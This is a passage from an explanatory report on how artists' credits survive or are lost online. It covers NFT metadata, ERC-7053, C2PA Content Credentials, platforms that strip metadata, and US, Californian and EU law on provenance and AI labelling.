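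The metadata is not much help either. Li, Yecies and colleagues (2025), in *Are NFTs Ready to Keep Australian Artists Engaged?*, identified 43,810 ERC-721 contracts and retrieved metadata for 16,784. Only 203 of these files had copyright or licence information. The researchers then searched the usable metadata for 16,812 names supplied by the Australian Copyright Agency and got 199 matches. But the list contained erroneous names, including "What", which produced 103 matches, and "ME", which produced ten. At least 113 of the 199 matches were therefore wrong, and the search could also miss artists who mint under a nickname.

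### Identity checks and copy detection

In 2021, the art marketplace Foundation required every seller to show who they were. Marketplaces commonly asked sellers to prove they controlled a social media account, and some asked for draft files of the artwork. For an illustrator like Helen Green, who is already known by her Tumblr account, linking that account to her Ethereum address would be good evidence of her identity. A draft file is also harder for a thief to supply than the finished picture.

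OpenSea made verification optional, and Das and colleagues found that it had verified only 0.4% of sellers. Some scammers got a verification badge by submitting social media accounts without proving they owned them. Others pasted an image of the badge onto their profile picture. Between June and December 2021, OpenSea took down 4.88% of verified collections and 4.78% of unverified ones. A badge was clearly not a reliable sign of authorship, though the similar takedown rates don't prove that verification was useless, since OpenSea may have watched verified collections more closely.

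In 2021, Das and colleagues found no marketplace that automatically checked whether other tokens already used an image. OpenSea later added warnings about possible copies, but according to *Visually Wired NFTs* (2023), these applied to whole collections and did not identify the copied tokens. A detector that looks only at existing tokens would also miss a stolen image that no one had tokenized before.

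### Numbers Protocol and ERC-7053

Another approach is to record more of the picture's history. In *ERC-7053*, Chen and Yang (2023) propose a standard entry called a commit. It contains the address of the person making the entry, an identifier computed by hashing the media file, and any information that person wants to add. The contract saves the block number, which dates the entry. Anyone with the same file can compute the identifier and look up its commits, whoever made them. As on Mediachain, a gallery could add licence terms without overwriting the artist's entry.

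The standard leaves it to users and applications to check whether a commit is true, so a thief can add his own name to the artist's file. Editing the picture changes its identifier, so the new version has no history unless the editor or their software links it to the old one.

Numbers Protocol, whose staff helped write the standard, runs a blockchain for these entries and combines them with C2PA records inside the files. Slides from Numbers Protocol (2024) present a picture's edits as an "Asset Tree". For screenshots that have lost their C2PA data, the slides propose using an AI image search to find the registered original, then looking up its blockchain history. As with Mediachain, the visual search has to identify the picture before the ledger can be used.

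Numbers Protocol's *Why Rebrand* describes two projects that used the system, one in which Reuters photojournalists registered news images over 78 days of the 2020 US presidential election period, and an archive of more than 10,000 drawings by children in Ukraine. In 2026 the company's website advertised "67M+ Assets Verified", but this total does not show how many artists registered their own work or how many strangers used the system to trace a picture.

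The project was still active in 2026. In April, Numbers Protocol (2026) announced an update to its camera app, ProofSnap, and described the app as the only one on Android or iOS to support both C2PA and ERC-7053. If that is right, other app makers had shown little interest in combining the two almost three years after Chen and Yang proposed ERC-7053. In June, Numbers Protocol's *Weekly Summary Letter* (2026) was still promoting C2PA records anchored on the company's blockchain. But the company's plans now extended well beyond attribution, to payments by AI systems and a record of rentals at a ski chalet in Niseko, Japan.

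### Looking up the cropped illustration

If the artist registered the original with ascribe or made an ERC-7053 commit, a stranger who has only the captioned crop couldn't find either entry by hashing it, because the crop's hash differs from the original's. If she minted the original as token 17, the token links to the picture, but the stranger would need a link from the picture to the token. An ordinary image search might find the token's marketplace page, but that page could show a collector as the owner and would name the artist only if somebody had entered her name.

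The result is worse if the second person registers the crop. Anyone who looks up that exact file's hash will find the second person's valid, dated entry but not the artist's earlier one. Someone with only the third person's screenshot will find nothing.

The second person's entry would lead the stranger to the artist only if it linked to hers. He could add the link himself if he knew who drew the picture and wanted to credit her. His editing software could add it automatically if her record was still in the file when he opened it.

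## C2PA Content Credentials: a signed history inside the file

Some editing software can already add this link. When a user opens a picture that contains a C2PA record, software that supports the standard can copy the old record into the new file and add one of its own. These records are publicly called Content Credentials. C2PA built them from ordinary hashes and digital signatures to avoid the complexity of a blockchain, although some of its members have added one. The history is usually inside the file, so anyone with an intact copy can read it without searching a registry.

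The standard brought together two earlier projects. Adobe had started the Content Authenticity Initiative to attach a history to creative work and news photos. The BBC and Microsoft backed Project Origin, which was meant to let people check that a news item came from the broadcaster it appeared to come from. On 22 February 2021 the three organisations founded C2PA with the chip companies Arm and Intel and the photo-verification company Truepic. C2PA announced its first full specification in January 2022. Sony joined the steering committee that March. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon followed in 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026. By then the standard had reached version 2.4.

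### What a manifest contains

Each signed record is called a manifest. Its smallest part is an assertion, a single labelled statement about the file. One assertion might list the edits someone made, while another holds a thumbnail or the make of the camera. Under version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026), the signing software computes a hash of each assertion and lists the hashes in a document called the claim. It then signs the claim with a private key and attaches the certificate for the matching public key.

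Signing the claim protects every assertion whose hash it lists. Changing an assertion changes its hash, and correcting the hash in the claim breaks the signature. A thief can still discard the whole manifest and sign a different one with their own certificate.

The signer vouches only for its own statements, which C2PA calls created assertions. The claim may also have a separate list of gathered assertions, which the software picked up elsewhere. Anything a person types in belongs in that second list. So if an artist types her name into her drawing program, the program's signature shows that the name was in the record when it was signed, but not that the name is hers.

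The software should also send the signature to a time-stamping authority, a service that signs and dates it. The manifest would otherwise stop being valid when the signer's certificate expires, but the time-stamp lets people go on checking it indefinitely. The time-stamp serves much the same purpose as ascribe's Bitcoin entries, except that the reader has to trust the service instead of a ledger.

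### The hash and the bytes it skips

Every standard manifest must have a hard binding, which in the simplest version is a hash of the file's bytes. Because the manifest is itself part of the file, writing the hash into it would change the file, and so change the hash.

C2PA solves this by leaving the manifest's own bytes out of the hash. The software first embeds a manifest with blank spaces for the hash and the signature. It hashes everything outside the manifest, writes the result into its space, and then signs the claim. It fills any leftover space with zeros to keep the manifest the same length, because in a JPEG the manifest comes before the picture data and a change in length would shift that data. The skipped bytes are called an exclusion range. In an example from the specification, the range starts at byte 9,960 and is 4,213 bytes long, so the hash covers everything except bytes 9,960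 to 14,172. C2PA prefers a single exclusion range where possible, since an attacker could try to insert data anywhere the hash doesn't cover. For JPEGs and PNGs, it recommends a more structured method that hashes named sections of the file.

An exclusion range may also contain ordinary metadata. C2PA mentions an unverified user name as something the hash could skip. If an illustrator's IPTC creator field falls inside the range, someone can replace her name with his own and the file will still pass the check. C2PA advises software to protect this metadata where possible. Even then, the signer is not answerable for a name in an IPTC field unless the software has also copied it into one of the created assertions. Anyone looking for the artist should therefore read the manifest and be wary of the older fields stored beside it.

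### Trust lists and the conformance programme

Anyone can make their own key and certificate, and a manifest signed with them will pass the mathematical checks. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls such a manifest "valid", meaning nobody has tampered with it. For a manifest to be "trusted", the signer's certificate must also trace back to an authority on the C2PA Trust List. C2PA keeps a separate list for time-stamping authorities.

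Checking software can let users add their own authorities or keep a private address book of signers they know. The address book must start empty, and only the user can add to it. An artist's regular clients could use it to recognise her home-made certificate, but a stranger who came across her drawing would see an unknown signer.

Software makers get certificates that trace back to the main list through C2PA's conformance programme, which opened on 4 June 2025. It assesses products that write Content Credentials, products that check them, and the authorities that issue the certificates. The programme has several security tiers, and Adobe reported that Google's Pixel 10 phone had reached the highest.

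By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. Those 31 companies are few compared with the 6,000 members and affiliates that, C2PA said in February, had live applications of Content Credentials. Many of the 6,000 may use another company's software, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks. Still, an artist could easily find that her favourite program writes records that are valid but not trusted.

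The word "trusted" also overstates what the list establishes. The signer on a C2PA record is normally software or a camera, so a trusted record shows that a recognised product signed it. The user may still have given that product false information. There are also objections to the security of the design, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) warns against relying on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence yet.

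### From the crop back to the artist

Suppose the artist with the square illustration draws it in a program that supports C2PA. When she exports the finished picture, the program writes a manifest like this one, which is much simplified:

```
MANIFEST A, in illustration.jpg

Assertions
  actions        created, as a digital drawing
  thumbnail      small copy of the whole drawing
  identity       the artist's name and linked account
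  file hash      4f9a...  (skips the manifest's own bytes)
Claim            hashes of the four assertions
Signature        drawing program's certificate, 3 March
```

The second person makes his captioned crop in an editor that also supports C2PA. The editor notices Manifest A when he opens the picture, checks it, and records the illustration as an ingredient, C2PA's name for an earlier file that went into the present one. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Ingredients*, an ingredient's own manifests go into the new file with it. The crop therefore contains two manifests:

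```
MANIFEST B, in crop.jpg (the active manifest)

Assertions
  actions        opened ingredient 1; cropped; added text
  ingredient 1   illustration.jpg, parent of this picture
                 has Manifest A; passed its checks when opened
  thumbnail      small copy of the captioned crop
  file hash      b27c...  (skips the manifests' own bytes)
Claim            hashes of the four assertions
Signature        editing program's certificate, 9 March

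MANIFEST A, copied from illustration.jpg
```

A stranger who downloads crop.jpg can upload it to a free checking site. The site starts with Manifest B, the last one in the file. It verifies the signature and certificate, recomputes the hash of each assertion, and compares the hash of the crop with b27c. All the checks pass, so the crop is exactly what the editing program exported on 9 March. The site then follows the ingredient entry to Manifest A, verifies the drawing program's signature, and finds the artist's name.

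The crop has 49% of the original pixels, but the same steps would work if it had 1%. There is also practically no risk of the false matches that occur in image search, because the software follows a reference to a particular record instead of looking for similar images. A wrong name can get into the chain only if a person or a faulty program puts it there.

However, the stranger can't check the hash of illustration.jpg in Manifest A, because they have only the crop and so have nothing to compare with 4f9a. C2PA instead has the editing program check the original when the user opens it and save the result in the new manifest. The stranger has to trust that this result is genuine. The thumbnail in Manifest A offers some protection, since it shows the whole drawing and the drawing program signed it. If someone had attached the artist's manifest to an unrelated picture, a person comparing the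 thumbnail with that picture would probably notice, though an automatic check might not.

The crop has one parent, but a picture can have several ingredients. If the second person had pasted the illustration into a collage, the software would have recorded it and the other pictures he used as components. C2PA's implementation guidance adds a category for material given to a generative model, such as a prompt or a starting image. An artist's record could therefore survive when somebody uploads her drawing to an image generator and asks for a variation, if the generator's software reads and keeps the record. Each ingredient can have its own ingredients, a structure C2PA compares to a family tree.

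A tree can also have gaps. If the second person crops the picture in an older program that preserves metadata without understanding it, Manifest A may stay in the file, but the hash check will fail because the picture has changed. The stranger could still read the artist's name there, and the name might be right, but the check would also fail if someone had copied her manifest onto another picture. If someone later opens the cropped picture in a program that supports C2PA, that program's signature will cover the cropped file, but its list of edits may not mention the crop.

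The chain also survives only if each editor chooses to keep it. C2PA advises against replacing a file's existing manifests, but accepts that a publisher may want to remove all details of how an image was captured and edited, leaving only its own publishing information. The published image would then have a valid credential that named the publisher but not the artist.

The third person's screenshot is a new file and has no manifest. A checking site will find no Content Credentials, just as it would for the many pictures that never had any. Websites that strip metadata on upload also remove the manifest. Quinn (2025) acknowledged in slides for the IPTC that this is an obvious shortcoming of signed metadata. C2PA's remedy is to use watermarks and fingerprints to find a stored copy of the manifest.

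### How an artist's name gets into the record

The identity entry in Manifest A is not part of C2PA's core standard. Earlier versions had places for naming people, but C2PA removed them in version 2.0 in January 2024 and limited its default trust list to certificates for hardware and software. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* refers anyone who wants to name a person or organisation to the specifications of a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG).

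The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* lets a named person or organisation document their relationship to a picture independently of the software that signs the manifest. This is useful because the drawing program cannot verify who is using it. The identity assertion has its own signature, so a reader can check the artist's name separately from the program's list of edits.

There are two ways to make that signature. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAWG identity assertions* recommends certificates for large organisations, such as a newspaper. Few illustrators would bother to get one. Individuals can instead use an identity claims aggregator, a service that checks evidence from social media sites or companies that verify identity documents. The aggregator then signs a credential for one picture, so a thief can't attach it to a different picture.

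Adobe's Content Authenticity web app, which opened as a free public beta in April 2025, lets individual artists link their social media accounts, confirm their names through LinkedIn's verification, and attach these details to a batch of finished images. Artists can use it whatever program they draw in. But because the app receives only the finished image, it cannot check whether the uploader drew it.

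A linked account proves that the person who linked it controls it. As on the NFT marketplaces, this is good evidence for an artist who is known by that account, and it gives the stranger a way to contact her. It would be much weaker evidence for an account that mostly reposts other people's art, which its owner could also link truthfully. The stranger would have to visit the page and judge whether it looks like it belongs to the person who made the picture.

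Readers also have to decide which aggregators to trust. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion* explains that anyone can create a certain kind of digital identity and use it to issue credentials, even in someone else's name. Such a credential would have a valid signature. The Initiative's software therefore trusts only aggregators on an approved list. The core trust list covers the signing product, not the aggregator, so a picture could have a trusted manifest and an artist's name that nobody reliable has checked. A site that displays both under one reassuring icon would hide this difference from viewers.

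### Privacy, redaction and opting in

A record that helps a stranger find an artist can also help someone who wants to harm her. In C2PA's own example of a photograph, the camera's manifest includes the GPS location, which could lead someone to a photographer's home or identify a person who filmed the police. An artist who draws under a pseudonym may want credit without giving her legal name. An aggregator that checks only her social media account could allow this, but a service that requires identity documents would at least have to see her legal name.

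C2PA first replies that Content Credentials are voluntary. It strongly encourages software makers to let people choose what goes into the record, and it keeps names out of the core standard partly to protect privacy. This works only if people can leave credentials out without arousing suspicion, and C2PA's advice on this is inconsistent. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether to distrust media without credentials, and adds that it does not intend to create a two-tier system. In its deployment guidance, it tells organisations to treat pictures with missing credentials "cautiously". If most people follow the deployment guidance, artists who leave out credentials to stay anonymous will have their pictures treated with suspicion.

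The other reply is redaction, which lets software delete assertions from a picture's older manifest when someone uses the picture as an ingredient. The older claim still lists the deleted assertion's hash, so its signature remains valid, and the new claim records what is missing. Readers can see that a location was removed, for example, but not what it was. The software must not delete the list of actions or the hard binding, because readers need them to follow the picture's history. In one of C2PA's scenarios, a human rights organisation passes on footage of police violence after redacting details about the person who filmed it.

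Redaction changes only the new file and whatever people make from it. If the original is already online, anyone who has a copy can still read the location. C2PA also recommends that online stores of manifests let creators remove their records or decide which ones the public can search, since a store could otherwise bring back details that someone had redacted.

The same tool can be used against an artist. The rules that protect the actions and the hard binding do not protect an identity assertion, so the second person's software could delete the artist's name from Manifest A when he makes his crop. A checker would still show that an identity assertion had been there, but the stranger would not learn whose it was. Somebody who later edits the crop could also delete its ingredient entry. If nothing else in the file refers to Manifest A, the software then has to remove that manifest too. C2PA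 cannot easily prevent this without also preventing the human rights organisation from protecting its source, because software cannot reliably distinguish between the two uses.

### Signing at the moment of capture

Photographers can start the record earlier than illustrators, because a camera can sign a picture as it takes it. Sony designed its Camera Authenticity Solution for news organisations, and some of its Alpha cameras can sign photos internally and record depth information with them. The depth information is meant to expose photos of a screen that are presented as real scenes. The iPhone 18 Pro, announced on 9 September 2026, has a main camera sensor that can sign the pixels it records (Apple, 2026). According to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026), photographers who turn on the Reference Image feature get an unalterable version of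 what the camera captured before any editing. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reported that capture would not be available at launch in China or the EU, although EU users could view reference images.

Apple compares the reference image to a negative, which is a good comparison for attribution. Film photographers could settle an argument over who took a picture by producing the negative, which showed the whole frame. If Dan Taylor had a signed original of his fisheye shot from the Web Summit, he could show the parts that other people had cropped out and prove that they came from a camera, which someone who had only copied the published version could not do. But the signature identifies the camera, not the person holding it, and it doesn't help a stranger with a screenshot find Taylor. It helps illustrators even less, because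 a digital drawing isn't made with a camera. An artist who works on paper could photograph her drawing with a signing camera, but anyone with a good print could do the same, and the depth information would show a flat sheet in both cases.

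## What platforms do to credentials, and what the law requires of them

A signed manifest can lead a stranger to the artist only if every website along the way leaves it in the file. Social networks and news sites usually serve their own copies of a picture, in several sizes, instead of the uploaded file, and they may treat the manifest in one of three ways. A platform can keep the manifest in the copies, so that anyone who downloads the picture can check it. It can read the manifest on upload and show a label beside the picture, but serve copies without the manifest. Or it can discard the manifest without reading it. A label is better than nothing, but it is lost when people save the picture and post it elsewhere.

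### What happened to test uploads

Platforms were losing artists' names long before C2PA existed. In 2016, IPTC tested 15 social media sites, repeating a test from 2013. Only Behance, a portfolio site for designers, did well at both keeping the metadata and displaying it. Ten sites removed at least some of the metadata from the copies that users downloaded, and some scored worse than in 2013.

Signed metadata did no better in October 2025. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and confirmed that the file contained Content Credentials, including the phrase "Issued by OpenAI". It then posted the video to eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the manifest, and none let users see what had been in it. Only YouTube labeled the video, with a note reading "Altered or synthetic content" that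 viewers had to open the description to see.

The test used one video from one generator, so it can't show how often platforms lose credentials, and a still image might have given a different result. But the owners of YouTube, Instagram and LinkedIn all sat on C2PA's steering committee.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test the same month. It published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them (33%) as AI. Pinterest did best with 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no others.

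The second audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, followed in March 2026. It used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. An analysis of the results by IPTC (2026) helps explain the scores:

| Platform | Share labelled as AI | Which generators' marks it recognised |
|---|---:|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | OpenAI's and Google's, but not Meta's |
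| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | about 50% | OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | about 33% | not Meta's |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | some of Meta's |

Meta's generator wrote "made by AI" in an ordinary IPTC metadata field, while OpenAI and Google put the same statement inside a C2PA manifest. LinkedIn read only the manifest. Pinterest read both the IPTC field and the manifests, but could not interpret Google's manifests, which followed a different version of the C2PA specification from OpenAI's. If Indicator used about the same number of files from each company, a platform that missed every file from one company would score 67%, which is what LinkedIn and Pinterest got. So most of their failures probably came from consistent gaps in the software that an engineer could fix.

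Neither audit measured whether the manifest was still in the published file. A platform that labeled every AI image correctly but removed every manifest would get a perfect score. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. In that case, viewers get neither the label nor the record.

LinkedIn reads an image's Content Credentials but removes them from the copy it displays. By July 2026, according to IPTC, it showed a small "cr" icon on images with valid credentials, and clicking the icon showed the tool used and the owner of the signing certificate. Because the displayed image no longer contained the manifest, a user who downloaded it and uploaded it to a checking site would find no credentials. For the artist with the square illustration, the icon would normally lead only to the maker of her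 drawing program, and the stranger could no longer reach the part of the manifest with her name.

*Digital Provenance*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, cites a June 2026 test in which three of nine major platforms accepted signed files automatically. This is second-hand evidence of some progress, but accepting a signed file is only the first step, and LinkedIn accepts them too.

### Why platforms strip the data

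Much of the loss is a side effect of resizing. To shrink a JPEG, software decodes it into a grid of pixels, calculates a smaller grid, and saves that as a new file. The metadata is not part of the grid, so the new file contains it only if the software is written to copy it across.

A C2PA manifest copied unchanged into a resized file would fail its hash check, so the platform needs to sign a new manifest that records the resizing and names the uploaded file as an ingredient. It has to do this for every size it serves. Signing requires a certificate, and some computing for each copy, neither of which is needed to drop the manifest.

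Platforms also have a good reason to strip some metadata, such as GPS coordinates, which many people don't know their phones record. Removing all metadata protects these users without anyone having to decide which fields are dangerous. IPTC's *Photo Metadata Crawler* (2019), a set of conference slides, lists protecting journalists' sources among the reasons news sites remove metadata, and adds that their publishing software may remove it even if no one intended it to.

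C2PA's redaction feature is supposed to allow more selective removal, but according to IPTC few tools implement it well yet. Until they do, IPTC recommends "clean slate stamping", in which a news publisher strips every existing manifest and signs a new one containing only what it is willing to vouch for. This protects sources, but the new manifest would credit an illustrator only if the publisher added her name.

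The last reason is file size. KeyCDN's *An Overview of Image Metadata*, a web-hosting company's guide, cites research finding that metadata can account for more than 15% of a JPEG. The share is higher for small images, because the metadata doesn't shrink with the picture. A 30-kilobyte manifest would add 3% to a one-megabyte illustration but more than double the size of a 20-kilobyte thumbnail. That increase would matter to a site that serves billions of thumbnails.

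### How many published images carry a credential

IPTC's monthly Metawatch survey checks news photographs for embedded metadata. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that 15 of the 6,845 images in the 1 July 2026 run, or 0.22%, contained a C2PA manifest. The latest run, on 1 November, covered 7,350 images from 477 news sites in 122 countries. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) gives the share with a manifest as 0.54%, or about 40 images.

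Four of the 15 images from July came from IPTC's own website, which signs its pictures. The other 11 came from seven sites in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Mauritania, Chad, Cameroon, Japan and Nepal. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, Adobe three and the design service Canva two. No camera maker was among the signers, although one of the files could still have contained a camera's manifest as an ingredient. Thirteen manifests passed the checks. Of the other two, one had an expired certificate, and the other belonged to a picture that had changed after signing, which typically happens when a delivery service re-encodes the file.

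According to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), the program takes up to 20 recent articles from each site and checks the lead image of each. Lead images are the most likely to have kept their metadata, so the figure for all images on these sites is probably even lower. The survey doesn't cover social media, portfolio sites or shops, where most illustrators publish. It also can't distinguish pictures that lost their manifest from those that never had one, and the second group may well be much larger because so few cameras and programs sign by default.

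Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who writes about C2PA, gives a lower but rougher figure for FotoForensics, a site where people submit images for analysis. He reports that it receives about a dozen signed images a week, or around 600 a year out of 900,000 (0.07%), and that nearly all the signed images are AI-generated. Neither number is a reliable estimate for the whole internet, but a widely used system would appear more often in all but a very unusual sample. Someone who checks a random picture for Content Credentials today should expect to find none.

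Ordinary credits are more common in news photographs, but still uncommon. In 2018 IMATAG, a company that tracks images online, found a credit or copyright notice embedded in 8% of editorial images. IPTC applied the same definition to its September 2026 data and got 7.7%. The share with no metadata rose from 80% to 89.3%. The two surveys covered different sites and selected images differently, so the small changes don't mean much.

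Individual newspapers have changed a great deal. The share of USA Today's images with a credit rose from 0% in 2019 to 95% in 2026. Metawatch found similar results in each of its runs, which suggests that somebody at the paper fixed the publishing software. The Washington Post, which found eight platforms discarding provenance data, seems to have the same problem on its own site. IMATAG found credits in 31% of its images in 2019, but Metawatch found no embedded metadata in the ones it sampled in 2026.

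Even these figures overstate how often photographers are credited. Metawatch checks only whether the creator field contains something, so "AP" counts as much as the photographer's name. Mediachain's record for a Getty photograph of Alfred Hitchcock also looked complete, but it credited an organisation and left out the photographer.

### Delivery networks

Many websites deliver images through a content delivery network, or CDN, a company with servers around the world that store copies close to readers and often resize them for different screens. A newspaper can preserve a photographer's manifest throughout editing and still lose it in this last step.

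In February 2025 Cloudflare, which about 20% of the web uses, became the first major content delivery network to support Content Credentials. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Cloudflare becomes the first major content delivery network to implement Content Credentials* explains that the support is in Cloudflare Images, the company's service for resizing and delivering pictures. When a customer turns on "Preserve Content Credentials", Cloudflare keeps the existing manifest, including the artist's record, and signs a record of whatever it changes, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare integrates Content Credentials to preserve digital content authenticity*.

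The headline of PetaPixel's *Cloudflare Joins CAI and Enables Content Credentials for 20% of the Internet* (2025) overstates the change. The 20% includes every website that uses any Cloudflare service. Far fewer use Cloudflare Images, and each of those has to turn the setting on.

There is little sign of an effect so far. IPTC's *CDN analysis* compares how often news images from different networks still contain any IPTC metadata. The share was 7.4% for Cloudflare, 11.9% for Akamai, 12.5% for Amazon's CloudFront and 12.8% for images with no identifiable CDN. Fastly had the lowest share of the large networks, at 4.8%. Most images on every network therefore arrive without a creator's name in the file. These figures are for the older metadata, not C2PA, and they don't show that Cloudflare strips more than Akamai does, because different publishers use each network and many never embed any metadata.

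IPTC says that customers can configure most CDNs to preserve metadata. The remaining problem is largely that newsrooms have to know the setting exists and care enough about photographers' credits to accept slightly larger files.

### Does provenance promise too much?

According to Rubinlake's summary, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, a critique published by the American policy research organisation RAND, warns against promising more security than provenance systems can deliver. Rubinlake itself adds that a record of where content came from and who handled it does not establish that the content is accurate or complete.

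C2PA's supporters don't really dispute this. In its answers to common questions from publishers, IPTC states that Content Credentials don't show whether a picture is truthful and can't identify AI images that have no credentials. It also describes C2PA metadata as "removable by design", because so many legitimate tools remove metadata that a standard couldn't forbid it. IPTC hopes that people will eventually be wary of pictures without credentials, much as C2PA already advises in its deployment guidance. About half a percent of news photographs currently have manifests, so people who followed this advice now would distrust almost all of them.

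An artist who wants credit needs less from the system than a newsroom trying to expose a fake, because nobody has to establish that a drawing is true. But she does need the record of who made it to survive, and that depends on companies that have promised to preserve it voluntarily but have done so unevenly. This is the main argument for requiring them by law to preserve it.

### Section 1202: removing an artist's name

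Section 1202 of the Copyright Act, which Congress added in 1998, is the oldest of the relevant laws and the US law that most directly protects an artist's credit. It covers "copyright management information", which includes a work's title, the names of its author and copyright owner, and the terms for using it. The law prohibits intentionally removing this information without permission, and distributing copies while knowing that someone else removed it. A court can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation.

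In *Murphy v. Millennium Radio Group* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled that a photographer's printed credit counted as copyright management information, even though it wasn't in a digital record. An employee of a New Jersey radio station had scanned the photograph from a magazine and cut off the credit before the station posted the image online. By the same reasoning, a signature in the corner of an illustration should count, and so should an artist's name in an IPTC field or a C2PA manifest.

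However, the artist has to prove that the removal was intentional and that the person responsible knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that it would cause, help or hide copyright infringement. This second requirement makes it very hard to use the law against platforms. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), two photographers sued a company whose software removed metadata when estate agents uploaded and resized pictures of houses. The appeals court for the western states ruled for the company because the photographers had not shown that it had any reason to expect the missing metadata to lead to infringement. They had no evidence that anyone had ever used the metadata to prevent or detect infringement. A social network that strips metadata from everything to protect privacy and reduce file size could make a similar defence.

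Section 1202 works better against an individual who knowingly removes or changes a credit. In *Mango v. BuzzFeed* (2020), a BuzzFeed journalist took a photograph from the New York Post and replaced the photographer's credit with the name of a law firm. The photographer won $5,000 for the false credit, on top of $3,750 for the copying. The artist in the running example would first have to find the second person. She would then have a reasonable case if he cropped out her signature so that he could post the drawing as his own, but perhaps not if he cropped it to fit his caption and never thought about the signature.

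American judges disagree about whether section 1202 covers altered copies such as the crop. Some have ruled that it applies only when the copy without the credit is otherwise identical to the original. Under this test, a thief could avoid the law by making a few changes to the picture, and the captioned crop might not be covered even though anyone could recognise the drawing. Other judges reject the test because it does not appear in the statute. In 2024 the trial judge in *Doe v. GitHub*, a case about computer code, referred the question to the appeals court that had decided *Stevens*.

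The same disagreement has affected lawsuits over AI training. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, visual artists argued that the companies behind several image generators had removed their credits. The judge dismissed those claims in August 2024 because the generators' outputs were not identical to the artists' pictures, but let the ordinary copyright infringement claims proceed. In New York, The Intercept, a news site, got further with a claim that OpenAI had removed authors' names when it assembled its training data, before any output existed.

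Authors suing Meta lost on a different point in June 2025. The judge had ruled that, on the evidence in that case, Meta's training on their books was fair use and therefore not infringement, so removing the copyright notices could not have helped to hide any infringement. If other courts follow this reasoning, an artist who loses on fair use will also lose her claim over credits removed from training data.

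### California: a duty to keep the record, but not the name

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) applies to companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must mark the images, video and audio their systems create with a hidden disclosure of the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier. They must also provide a free detection tool. An amendment, AB 853, moved the law's effective date from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026. *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator's review of the resulting tools, concluded that they needed work.

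AB 853 also created the first duties aimed at platforms, covering social networks, file-sharing sites, mass messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. They will have to detect provenance data in a recognised format, tell users when the data indicates that AI made or substantially altered a picture or that a camera captured it, and let users inspect the data. Where technically feasible, they must not knowingly strip it. These duties begin on 1 January 2027, not in 2026 as the Washington Post reported. Duties for camera and phone makers begin in 2028.

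This would outlaw what all eight platforms did to the newspaper's Sora video, and would require LinkedIn to do more than remove the manifest and show an icon. But the duty applies to "system provenance data", which the law defines as information that can't reasonably be associated with a particular user. An artist's name falls into a separate category, "personal provenance data". A platform could keep the statement that a drawing program made an illustration, delete the artist's name, and apparently still comply.

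Artists might benefit anyway. The artist's name and the system data are usually in the same signed manifest, and removing one while keeping the other valid takes more work than leaving both alone, so a platform may keep the whole manifest. A more cautious platform could copy the system data into a new record without any names and discard the original. The large platforms' choice between these will matter more to illustrators than almost anything else in the law, and it will not be clear until 2027. An artist whose name is deleted can't sue the platform under this law, which leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general and to city and county lawyers.

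### Europe: marking what AI made

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so that it can be detected as artificial. The marking must be effective, robust and able to work with other systems, as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or that don't substantially change what the user gave them, are exempt. The rule began to apply on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply, under changes that the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026.

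A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can comply. According to IPTC, it recommends using a watermark alongside C2PA metadata, so that the watermark may survive if a platform strips the metadata. Article 50(2) itself applies to the companies that provide the generators and does not require a social network to preserve a manifest that an illustrator attached to her own work.

AI Frontiers' *AI content must now carry a label* explains that the EU and California rules both rely heavily on one field in the C2PA record. The field, called digitalSourceType, states whether a camera captured the content, an AI generated it, or it is a combination of the two. It has no place for a name. If somebody asks an image generator for a variation on the artist's illustration, the company must mark the result as artificial, but neither rule requires the mark to mention her drawing. If that person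 instead crops the drawing by hand and posts it as his own, there is nothing to mark because no AI was used.

C2PA records can include a statement, signed by the creator, that others may not use the work for AI training. In July 2026 the European Commission was considering this as one of several ways for creators to opt out, with a final list due late that year. But a site that strips metadata would remove the opt-out along with the artist's name, so a company collecting images from that site would never see it.

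Lawmakers had reasons to keep names out of the marking rules. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* warns that products may not follow C2PA's guidance on letting people choose what they disclose. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker enters her name, email address and country when she installs her editing software, then forgets about it. Later she captures evidence of a company's wrongdoing and wants to pass it anonymously to investigative reporters. Her software supports C2PA, and if it writes those details into the file, a platform that preserved every record would help expose her. The same platform would best serve an illustrator who wants credit, so a law that protected artists' names would have to apply only to names that people had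 deliberately chosen to publish.

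## Durable Content Credentials: finding the record again from the picture

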